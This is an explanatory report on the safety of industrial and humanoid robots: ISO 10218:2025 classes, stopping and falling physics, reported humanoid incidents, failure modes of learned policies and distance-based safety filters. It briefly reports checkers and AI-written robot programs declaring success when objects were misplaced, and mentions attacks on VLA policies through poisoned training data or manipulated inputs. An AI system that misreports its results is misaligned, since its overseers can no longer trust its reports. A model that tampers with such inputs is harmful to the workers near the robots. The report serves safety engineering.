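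The specification limits pressure as well as force, which matters most for edges and small tools. Zanella and colleagues note that when pressure is the limiting factor, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. A robot that is safe with a padded gripper may therefore be unsafe with a screwdriver at the same speed.

These limits leave some margin because pain begins before injury. Their main weakness is that they come from tests of slowly applied pressure on 100 healthy adults. According to the specification, better data may change the values. The rule for the robot's mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too cautious but, in some arm positions, missed effects that could endanger people.

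Many installations combine the two methods. The machine runs fast when nobody is near, and when somebody approaches it slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, the first major revision since 2011. They incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, left its contact limits unchanged, and dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) says in Part 2 that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, and ISO contrasts a robot handling a hot metal bolt with one handling a box of paper tissues. Buying an arm that stops on contact does not by itself make it safe for people to share a workplace with it.

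Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts weighing no more than 10 kilograms, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second or less, and a maximum force of 50 newtons or less. All other robots are Class II. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that the classification depends on what the arm could do without its safety functions. An arm that can reach 1 metre per second is therefore Class II even if its owner always runs it at a quarter of that speed. The mass of a moving base counts too, so most mobile robots will also be Class II.

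Fifty newtons is below the level at which pain began anywhere on the body in the Mainz tests, so Part 1 accepts less reliable safety functions on Class I robots (PL b) than on Class II robots (PL d). A Class I application can still be dangerous if the arm holds a blade, for example, and the designer may then need a higher performance level than the robot provides. Ferraro and colleagues show that if a stop relies on a PL b robot and a PL c gripper in series, the whole function normally reaches only PL b.

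The new edition is also much more explicit about safety functions. Nelson Shea says the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few, while the new one requires more than 20. One of the additions limits stopping time and another limits stopping distance, both of which matter for the separation calculation. If a safety function guarantees that the robot stops within 0.4 seconds, the engineer can rely on that figure in the calculation. Part 2 lists safety functions for the whole installation and gives each a default performance level. A designer who departs from a default has to justify it with a more detailed risk assessment.

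Cybersecurity is new in both parts. Manufacturers and integrators must assess whether an attacker could create a danger to people and, if so, add protection. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, gives examples such as closing unused network ports, changing default passwords and encrypting communications. An attacker who raised a robot's speed limit could make it dangerous without altering its task program. The new edition therefore also provides for checksums, numbers calculated from the safety settings that change when the settings do. An employer who compares a checksum with the original can see that something has changed, though the checksum doesn't prevent tampering.

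### Why a faulty program need not be dangerous

If a programming error sends a welding arm the wrong way at full speed, the arm may wreck a fixture or a car door, but a proper cage will keep it from reaching anyone outside. If somebody opens the gate, the interlock stops the arm whatever the program is doing. In an open cell, the scanner signals the safety controller, which stops the robot without relying on the task program.

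If safety depends on a robot moving slowly near people, OSHA says a safety function separate from the robot's program should monitor its speed. That function typically reads the robot's motion through two channels that check each other, so a single fault does not disable it. If the arm exceeds the speed limit, the safety system cuts the power.

To protect people from a fenced welding robot, engineers have to show that the fence is strong enough, the sensors and stops work reliably, and the distances are right. They do not have to prove that the welding program is correct, so replacing it with a learned policy would not weaken the argument for the fence. This is the most important difference between protecting people from fixed automation and trusting a robot to behave well.

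Without a fence, safety depends more on what the robot is programmed to do. A force limit calculated for a padded gripper no longer protects people if the program makes the robot pick up a knife. Even a fence may not stop a heavy part that the gripper throws at high speed, unless the designer allowed for that. The safety hardware can override the program, but engineers still need to know which tools and loads the robot will use and where it could trap someone.

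Making fixed automation safe requires knowing the layout around it. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment for each application, even when the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway. An engineer can make this assessment for an arm that stays in one place. Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover workplaces open to the public or the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a moving platform.

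Finally, this approach needs a safe state that the robot can reach whenever something goes wrong. For most fixed arms, this is standing still with the motors off and the brakes on. The arm will not fall over, because it is bolted to the floor. Stopping this way can still be dangerous if a person is already trapped, or if a gripper drops its load when it loses power. Designers can prepare for these cases by providing a way to move the arm by hand and using a gripper that holds on without electricity.

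## Why can a humanoid not simply be switched off?

Cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid usually makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its designers therefore have to find another safe state.

### How a robot falls

The simplest model of a standing humanoid is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a thin rod that pivots at the ankle. The height of the weight is that of the robot's centre of mass. As soon as the rod leans, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull grows with the lean. If the rod starts at rest and nothing corrects it, then for fairly small angles:

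θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t ÷ τ), with τ = √(h ÷ g)

Here θ₀ is the lean at the start, θ(t) the lean after t seconds, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The function cosh starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially, so after the first moments the lean multiplies by about 2.7 every τ seconds, where τ is the time constant.

For a hypothetical robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds. An uncorrected lean of 2 degrees grows to about 3 degrees in 0.3 seconds, 7.5 degrees in 0.6 seconds and 30 degrees in about one second.

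A working controller corrects the lean long before that, by pressing down with the toes or heels, swinging the upper body or taking a step. If the toes reach 15 centimetres in front of the ankle, pressing them down can stop this fall only during the first half-second or so. After that the robot normally has to step, and it needs a clear patch of floor to do so.

A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 620 joules (70 × 9.81 × 0.9), as much as a 15-kilogram box dropped from 4.2 metres. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for a brief knock to the chest works out at about 1.6 joules stored in the flesh. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, but even 1% of it would be about four times the chest limit.

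The model is rough. A real robot's mass extends from its feet to its head, so with its joints locked it topples a little more slowly than in the model. If the joints go limp, the robot also folds at the knees and hips, which makes it harder to predict where it will land.

### Stopping takes longer

All three stop categories have a drawback for a two-legged robot. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, so the robot falls. Joint brakes can hold an industrial arm up, but a humanoid whose joints lock in the middle of a step still topples. In a category 1 stop, the robot lowers itself into a stable position before losing power. That takes time, and the balance controller has to keep working until the robot is down. In a category 2 stop, the robot stands still with its motors on, so anyone beside it depends on the balance controller for as long as they stay there.

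If a humanoid takes two seconds to crouch, the formula for speed and separation monitoring gives a much longer distance than it did for a robot that brakes in 0.4 seconds. Both robots in the table approach at 1 metre per second and take 0.1 seconds to react, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

| Part of the distance (metres) | Robot that is safe once it has braked | Humanoid that is safe once it has crouched |
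|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.6 × 2.1 = 3.4 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Braking distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uncertainty about positions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.4** | **4.0** |

The humanoid in this example stops walking in 0.4 seconds and crouches on the spot. If it instead slowed down steadily over the whole two seconds, its braking distance would be 1 metre and the total about 4.8 metres.

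A designer can return to the 1.4-metre distance by treating a humanoid as safe when it is standing still. But then balancing becomes a safety function, and at PL d it must fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. Digit's 65,000 hours of operation are far too few to demonstrate that rate, even if it never fell.

### How Digit's stops have changed

Agility's work on Digit is the best-documented attempt to solve this problem, though most of the documentation comes from the company. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. Stopping when a signal is lost is a sensible precaution for a caged arm, but Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller, which created a risk the company had not accounted for.

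Agility then added an onboard safety controller to Digit, which the company says can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which Digit uses when communication fails too, and a pendant that the customer's staff can use to intervene.

Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions that meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). Agility's account does not explain how the robot would get down safely if its balance software failed. The safety controller could cut the power, but Digit would still fall.

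Agility admits that these measures were not enough to guarantee people's safety, and has kept every Digit in the field inside a workcell. In 2025 its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, told a trade show that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids from any maker (Tech Briefs, 2025). She used cooperative safety to mean that a person and a robot can share a space as long as they don't handle the same things, and collaborative safety to mean that they can hold the same part at the same time.

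In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The company says the robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

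These are the maker's claims about a robot due to reach customers in 2027. The video shows that Digit 5 can kneel, but an engineer would also need to know how long kneeling takes with a full load and how often the robot falls in the process. Corners are difficult because someone who appears two metres away and keeps walking at 1.6 metres per second reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds, when a two-second crouch is only a little more than half finished.

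Sensors elsewhere in the building could detect that person earlier. Agility is working with FORT Robotics on such a system and on a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). External sensors make the robot's safety depend on communication again, as the old external controller did, so what Digit 5 does when the link fails will matter as much as what the sensors can detect.

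Agility's commercial reason for removing the barriers is to save space. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, each enclosure covers just under 19 square metres. A circle with a radius of four metres, the separation distance in the example above, covers about 50 square metres. Unlike a walled workcell, the circle would be open to people, but the robot would have to stop work whenever someone entered it. Removing the walls will therefore save much less room than Diez's comparison suggests unless Digit 5 can make itself safe quickly.

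### Loads, pinch points, batteries and walkways

Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from about 35 pounds (16 kilograms) for its predecessor. If a 70-kilogram robot holds 23 kilograms 40 centimetres in front of its ankles, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 10 centimetres. That is two-thirds of the way to the toes in the earlier example, so the robot has to lean back. If its gripper then fails and the load slips, the robot is leaning too far back and can fall. A caged arm whose gripper fails usually just drops the box.

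Wise listed payload control among seven problems the industry must solve before humanoids can leave the workcell. Another difficulty, she said, is that warehouse vehicles stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid must touch things to be useful. A robot that stopped whenever an object came close could not pick up a tote. A humanoid has to reach for the tote but stop if someone's hand is resting on the rim.

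A humanoid also has many parts that can hurt someone. Its hands, elbows, knees and forehead differ in shape and effective mass, so the acceptable contact speed differs for each. A person's fingers can get caught between its upper arm and torso, or behind a knee as it bends. Sitting down closes the knees and hips, so a movement meant to protect people could trap the hand of someone leaning on the robot or trying to steady it.

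Before repairing a welding arm, a technician can isolate it by padlocking a switch on the wall. A humanoid carries its own battery, so the technician has to support the robot to keep it from collapsing, then disconnect the battery. A fall can also cause electrical damage. Landymore (2026) reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* that a Chinese robot training for a competition in August 2026 hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks.

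The battery also affects how often a humanoid walks among people. Ticong reported that Agility says Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, and that the company wants it to work more than 20 hours a day. That would take at least 13 charges a day. Unless the charger is beside the job, the robot must walk there and back each time, perhaps along a route that workers also use. If it sits down on that route whenever somebody comes near, it can trip people or block the way out in a fire.

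### Incidents so far

Most reports of humanoids hitting people or things come from tests and public shows, not from factory work. They are often based on short videos, and the causes are uncertain.

The best-known video, from May 2025, shows what appears to be a Unitree H1, a full-sized Chinese humanoid, hanging from a frame in a factory. The robot suddenly flails its arms and moves forward while two workers try to get away. Heise's *Malfunction* reports that engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. TechSpot called the cause unclear. New Atlas speculated that hanging by the head might have registered as a loss of balance and set off violent corrections.

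A second H1 incident two months later makes that explanation more plausible. The robot was hanging from a crane during a test by REK, an American robot-combat company, when it began to thrash and brought the crane down, narrowly missing the people nearby. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, noted that nobody had independently verified the clip of the incident. Dynamic Business quoted REK's Cix Liv as saying that the team had caused it by running a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. A balance controller relies on pushes of the foot to change the robot's lean. With nothing underfoot, a push has little effect, and the controller may keep commanding larger movements. Cutting the power is the right response for a robot on a secure hoist, because the hoist holds it up.

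Other robots have kicked people:

- In December 2025 a Unitree G1, the company's smaller humanoid, kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).
- In June 2026 a robot kicked a boy in the abdomen at a show in Xinjiang, as news reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe.
- A Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum's operator reached a settlement with her family, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

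None of the three accounts describes the robot losing its balance. A robot that performs a martial arts kick correctly can still injure a spectator, much as the die-casting robot in Michigan killed a man while running its program correctly. A barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have protected both children.

itbehere's *Viral* mentions the one reported injury here that followed a fall. A G1 lost its balance during a public performance in China earlier in 2026, and after it hit the ground its limbs kept moving and struck a nearby man on the nose. The lack of other cases is weak evidence that falls are harmless, because most humanoids at work have been behind barriers.

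In early 2026, staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had trouble stopping a humanoid robot that began knocking plates and chopsticks off a table while dancing for customers. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) cites an employee as saying that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Haidilao attributed the incident to staff moving the robot into a tight space at a customer's request. Three employees grabbed the robot, and one held it by the neck while using a phone to turn it off, ThePrint reported.

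TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* used the episode to argue for a proper stop button. A button would have been quicker than a phone, but if it simply cut the power, the robot might have fallen onto a table with hot soup on it. The staff holding the robot were also keeping it upright.

Agility believes that companies whose robots bump into or strike people in public have not made safety a priority. It has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with them, though its own robots have worked behind barriers, which the public shows evidently lacked.

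The most serious allegations concern Figure, whose humanoid is being tested at BMW. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns and had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in a steel refrigerator door, Newsio reported. He also alleges that Figure dropped work on certifying its emergency stop, according to Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

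Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will discredit his claims in court. No trial had tested them by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). Many industrial arms can also break a skull, which is why factories fence them off, so the force alone would not make Figure's robots unusual. The claim about the emergency stop, if true, is more troubling, because a strong robot that works near people needs a stop that its maker has shown to be reliable.

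### Lighter bodies, trained falls and wheels

Makers can reduce the harm from falls by building smaller robots. A 35-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.6 metres would release about 206 joules in a fall, a third as much as the 70-kilogram robot. That is still about 130 times the energy limit for a brief knock to the chest. The shorter robot also has less time to recover, because its lean grows from 2 to 30 degrees in about 0.84 seconds. Halving the weight also makes heavy lifting harder, because the load becomes a larger share of the total mass the robot has to balance.

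Developers can also control the fall by training a policy to bend the knees, turn away from people and land on padded parts. Even an unfinished crouch helps, because every 10 centimetres by which a 70-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass removes about 69 joules from any fall that follows. New Equipment Digest's product listing, *Digit*, claims that the robot can use its arms to slow its fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that cope with falls and hardware failures among recent research trends.

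Such methods need power and a working controller, so they can't help when either has failed. They may also protect the robot while putting bystanders at risk. A robot that stretches out its arms to break a fall covers more of the floor, and one that rolls sideways to protect its expensive head may roll into someone. A developer who wants to protect people has to train and test for that separately.

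A more direct solution is to mount the humanoid's torso and arms on a wide, heavy base with wheels, and brakes that lock them if the power fails. The report in Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines. It gives no accident data, but the physics of falling supports the claim.

A wheeled robot can still tip over if it brakes too hard. With its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and 30 centimetres behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when it decelerates at more than about 3.3 metres per second squared. It can therefore stop from 1 metre per second in about 0.3 seconds without tipping, and the separation distance of 1.4 metres is enough. Holding a load out in front or reaching higher lengthens the stop, but a safety controller can lower the speed limit to allow for both.

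Wheels have their own risks, such as running over feet, and they cannot climb ordinary stairs. The inability to climb stairs matters little on the flat floors where Digit moves totes and Figure's robot sorts parts, and a wheeled base would remove the main reason cutting the power is dangerous.

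## How do learned policies fail?

A programmed arm that puts a weld in the wrong place will usually do the same on the next car, so an engineer can replay the cycle, find the mistyped coordinate or worn gear, and correct it. A learned policy may place 50 parts correctly and then drop the next one because a shadow fell across it. The engineer won't find that mistake in a line of code, and may not be able to reproduce it with the same part once the shadow has moved.

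These errors are hard to reproduce even in a simulator. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the policy that won a 2025 contest in simulated household chores, using the published network and settings. On three of the 50 tasks, its score differed from the posted one by more than 27%. They suspect that tiny differences in lighting and shadows between runs changed what the robot did. Lighting at a loading dock varies far more than that from one hour to the next.

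### Scenes unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those that occur in use. For example, a robot that has learned to load an industrial washer may start missing the rack after a cleaner knocks its camera out of position.

Most measurements of this problem use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves bowls, bottles and boxes around a table. Many models complete more than 90% of them. But the test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes, so a policy can score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

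*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, changing one feature of the scene at a time. In unchanged scenes, π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, completed 94% of the tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 97%. The table compares these two with two newer models, from *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Model | Source | New lighting | Objects moved or added | New starting pose for the arm | Camera moved |
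|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 79.6% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 85.8% | 77.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 86.8% | 58.4% | 96.2% | 60.9% |
| MCF-Proto | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 98.3% | 82.1% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

New lighting has little effect on the best of these models, but every one of them still fails at least 30% of the time when the camera is moved. Another model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lost only 1.6 percentage points under new lighting, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. A factory can bolt a camera in place and check its alignment every shift, whereas a humanoid's cameras move with its body. That movement also varies the viewpoints in a humanoid's training images, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for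 humanoids.

Moving the target object further from its usual place makes learned policies fail more often. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that models' scores fell from above 90% to almost zero. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by swapping the positions of the target and another object. Five of six models then reached almost exclusively for the target's old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved target in 42 of 200 trials. The part of π0.5's network that processes the target's name responded to its new position in the image, even when the arm went to the old one.

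The researchers then blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. By a stricter count, the unmodified model had reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route from words to movement raised it to 64. π0.5 had evidently located the object, but a learned link between its name and its usual place often overrode that information. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. If the same thing happens with people, evidence that a network has detected a worker's hand would not show that the arm will avoid it.

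### Small errors over a long task

Suppose a robot picks up a tote two centimetres off-centre. Its next camera image looks slightly different from those in the demonstrations, so its next movement is a little less accurate, and the tote ends up further off-centre.

Long tasks would be hard even without this effect. If each step works 98% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step job succeeds 67% of the time. In *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), a policy completed 80.8% of single-step tasks it had trained on, 60.0% of familiar multi-step tasks and 30.6% of new multi-step tasks.

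*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,178 situations in which a model has made a mistake but could still finish the task. On the largest group of tasks, average success fell from 26.2% before the mistake to 0.3% after it. Repeated attempts often pushed objects into positions even less familiar to the model.

For a study by Rasouli and colleagues, eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the contest-winning policy. Failed grasps were the most common error. The robot also often collided with things, almost always ones it was not handling, such as a table. Sometimes it mixed up two chores and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. In a warehouse, a robot making similar errors might carry a tote to the wrong aisle and hit a ladder on the way.

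### Misread instructions

A supervisor might tell a robot to remove the cracked casting from a table, and the robot might take the good one because it sits where the robot normally picks up parts. Fei and colleagues produced a similar error by asking for tomato sauce in a scene where the models had always fetched soup. The models tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Zhou and colleagues entered a random string of letters as the instruction, the arm picked up the salad dressing as usual.

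Some policies still work when their instructions are reworded, but only because the instructions have little effect on them. A spoken "stop, there's someone behind you" may have just as little effect, so a stop command should never depend on the policy.

Newer models respond more to instructions but still often choose the wrong object. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5 failed 125 of 150 trials, 86 of them because it went for the wrong target. In real-robot trials for *VG-Steer* (2026), a policy grasped the wrong object in 11 of its 16 failures when the task changed. When the researchers moved the object instead, all 31 failures were missed grasps of the right object. These two kinds of failure need different fixes, so a single success rate is of little use to an engineer trying to correct them.

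### The right movement in the wrong situation

A robot can follow its instructions exactly and still hurt someone, for example by lowering a crate onto a pallet where a worker is kneeling.

HazardArena tests for this with pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement, where one task is harmless and the other is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The harmless task shows whether the robot can make the movement, so that failing to reach the stove through lack of skill isn't mistaken for caution.

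In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained four models only on harmless tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed dangerous tasks more often. The researchers then ran π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In the handover task, where a soft mannequin stood in for a baby, it completed 89% of the safe trials and 82% of the hazardous ones.

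In a simulated task with an electrical socket, π0 reached the point just before insertion in 80% of the dangerous trials and 78% of the harmless ones. It often failed at the insertion itself because it was clumsy, so the gap between the safe and hazardous figures does not mean that the policy sometimes refused.

Further training on examples of the robot backing away from dangerous tasks greatly reduced hazardous completions on the real arm, to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed at 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that looked and sounded alike, such as those that involved handing something to a baby. Workplaces have many such pairs. A robot may safely hand a box cutter to a packer, for example, but not to a visiting child.

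HazardArena also states the danger in the instruction, as in "Place the phone onto the cooktop". It tests whether a policy will refuse a dangerous instruction, but not whether it will notice a kneeling worker the instruction doesn't mention.

A programmed arm cannot distinguish a stove from a tray either, but it is safer in this respect because an engineer decides in advance what it will hold and where it will put it.

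### Carrying on after a missed grasp

Liu and colleagues describe a robot that failed to pick up a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. A machine-loading robot that did this might start the machine with no part inside, or leave a casting on the floor where somebody could trip over it. Many programmed grippers have a sensor that detects whether they are holding something, and the program stops if they aren't.

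Policies also act for short periods without new images. The six models that Liu and colleagues tested normally carried out eight movements, lasting 0.4 seconds in total, between images. Recovery became less likely as the researchers increased this to 32 movements, or 1.6 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.6 metres in that time, and the policy cannot respond until the 32 movements are finished.

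A separate check on the result helps, but it can be wrong too. The system in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* checks each step and retries if necessary. It failed only four of 150 trials, but in two of these it reported success although the object was in the wrong place. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested robots running programs written by AI. Misplaced objects made up 49% of the failures, and in 93% of those (nearly half of all failures) the program finished without reporting an error.

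### From simulated kitchens to factories

Much of this evidence comes from simulated household tasks, which are an imperfect substitute for factory work. Simulators still help to rank policies. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, where 1 is perfect. *SimFoundry* (2026) reached 0.911, but the correlation for an older simulator was more than 0.59 lower with the same policies, so the choice of simulator matters a great deal. Even when the correlation is high, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation may not do so on a factory floor.

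A policy's success rate in simulation is a poor guide to its safety on real robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms directly. It completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, a higher average than any of 40 specialised policies. On real arms, it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, so the researchers stopped the tests, though nobody was hurt.

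Factories are in some ways easier for robots than kitchens, because the parts are known and engineers can control the surroundings. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box that already held a product. At a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany, they added lights and fixed the box and bin in place. They collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all.

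The success rate still fell short of the team's expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts in the final unrestricted trials, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, where they would keep the box from closing flat. In 23% of the failed attempts, the robot took more than one bag. None of these errors would injure anyone directly, but if a box jams the next machine, a person may have to come in and clear it. The team had also made the workplace more like a conventional robot cell, which reduces the advantage of a general-purpose policy.

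The household tests are least informative about risks to people. LIBERO's scenes contain no workers. The standard score for the household chores counts only where the objects end up, so, as Rasouli and colleagues point out, a robot that drops a knife on the way can still get full marks.

### One update, many robots

Robots that run the same learned policy share its flaws, and a single update can introduce a new flaw in all of them on the same day. By contrast, when a cable wears out in one welding cell, the cell next to it usually keeps working.

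Suppose an update makes a policy misjudge shiny boxes, and the error shows up once in 2,000 hours of work. A company that tries the update on one robot for 16 hours a day would wait 125 days, on average, to see it. If the company installs the update on 500 robots, the error will occur about four times on the first day. Updating a few robots first limits the damage, but a short trial can easily miss the problem. Once the developers have corrected the policy, though, every robot can receive the correction overnight, whereas a mechanic has to repair worn cables one at a time.

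Security flaws can spread in the same way. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain that an attacker may be able to influence a VLA through its instructions, camera images, joint-position readings or training data. Training data are a particular concern because developers often combine demonstrations from many sources without checking them all. Tampering with these data could affect every robot that runs the finished policy. According to Sárosi, research on humanoid safety has given security less attention than physical hazards.

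Fixed robots can share flaws too, since many factories use the same controllers and connect them to a network. But when a humanoid works in the open, no fence protects people if an attacker takes over its software.

### Recovery as a safety benefit

The flexibility that makes learned policies hard to predict can also keep people out of danger. A programmed cell often stops when a part arrives crooked, and clearing jams is one of the jobs in which fixed robots kill people. If a cell handles 300 parts an hour and one in 1,000 arrives crooked, a technician has to go in about every three hours and 20 minutes. A learned policy that could pick up half of the crooked parts would halve those visits.

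Current models can recover from some failures. When a missed grasp left the object roughly where it was, the models that Liu and colleagues tested recovered in 7% to 57% of cases, depending on the model and the group of tasks. When the models first had to clear something else out of the way, they recovered in at most 12% of cases. Adding 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall rate on the largest group of tasks from 19.3% to only 23.6%.

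GPT-6 Astra showed some ability to correct itself without such training. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shifted each of its movements by an average of 10 centimetres, it still picked up the object in three of eight trials.

Newer policies also handle unfamiliar scenes better. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) randomly moved and turned the objects in their training scenes so that memorised movements no longer worked. They also gave the policy the objects' positions, which a separate network extracts from the camera image. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, the policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 0% to 11% for six earlier models. Part of that gap arose because the testers gave instructions differently. In an independent test that took its instructions from the same source as RageVLA's, π0.5 completed 26% of the changed tasks rather than 1%, compared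 with 52% for RageVLA.

The list of positions also makes errors easier to trace. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled it but left the images correct, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which confirms that the policy relies on the list. An engineer investigating a failed grasp could therefore check whether the list gave the wrong position for the object. The error would still be harder to trace than a wrong coordinate in a program.

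These studies counted completed tasks, not visits by technicians, so the safety benefit of recovery remains unmeasured. A bad retry could wedge a part more firmly and make the technician's visit longer. Any safety benefit would not depend on using a humanoid, because a fenced arm with a learned policy could retry in the same way.

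## Can a separate safety layer contain a learned policy?

A fence makes a welding robot safe without anyone having to check the welding program. Some robot developers want to do the same for learned policies. The policy can output any movement, but a simpler layer that engineers can check can block the movement before the robot carries it out. If this works, nobody needs to understand the policy to know that the robot will not hit a person.

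The crudest safety layer is a scanner that stops the robot whenever somebody comes near, so a robot working among people would keep stopping. A safety filter is less disruptive. It checks each movement the policy generates, allows the safe ones and changes the others as little as possible, for instance by slowing the arm or steering it around a worker's shoulder.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

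Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. To keep a robot at least 0.5 metres from a person, an engineer can choose:

h = d − 0.5

Here d is the distance between them in metres. A filter that waited until h reached zero would act too late, so it limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The gain γ sets how quickly the filter lets h shrink. If h shrinks as fast as this rule allows, it follows the curve h(0) × e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts outside the half-metre limit and always follows the rule therefore stays outside it.

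When the person stands still and the robot moves straight towards them, h shrinks at the robot's speed v. The rule then becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ × (d − 0.5)

With a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres. If the person is walking towards the robot, their speed is subtracted from these limits.

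| Distance (metres) | Highest approach speed, person standing still (metres per second) | Highest approach speed, person approaching at 1.6 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Must retreat at 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Must retreat at 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Must retreat at 1.6 |

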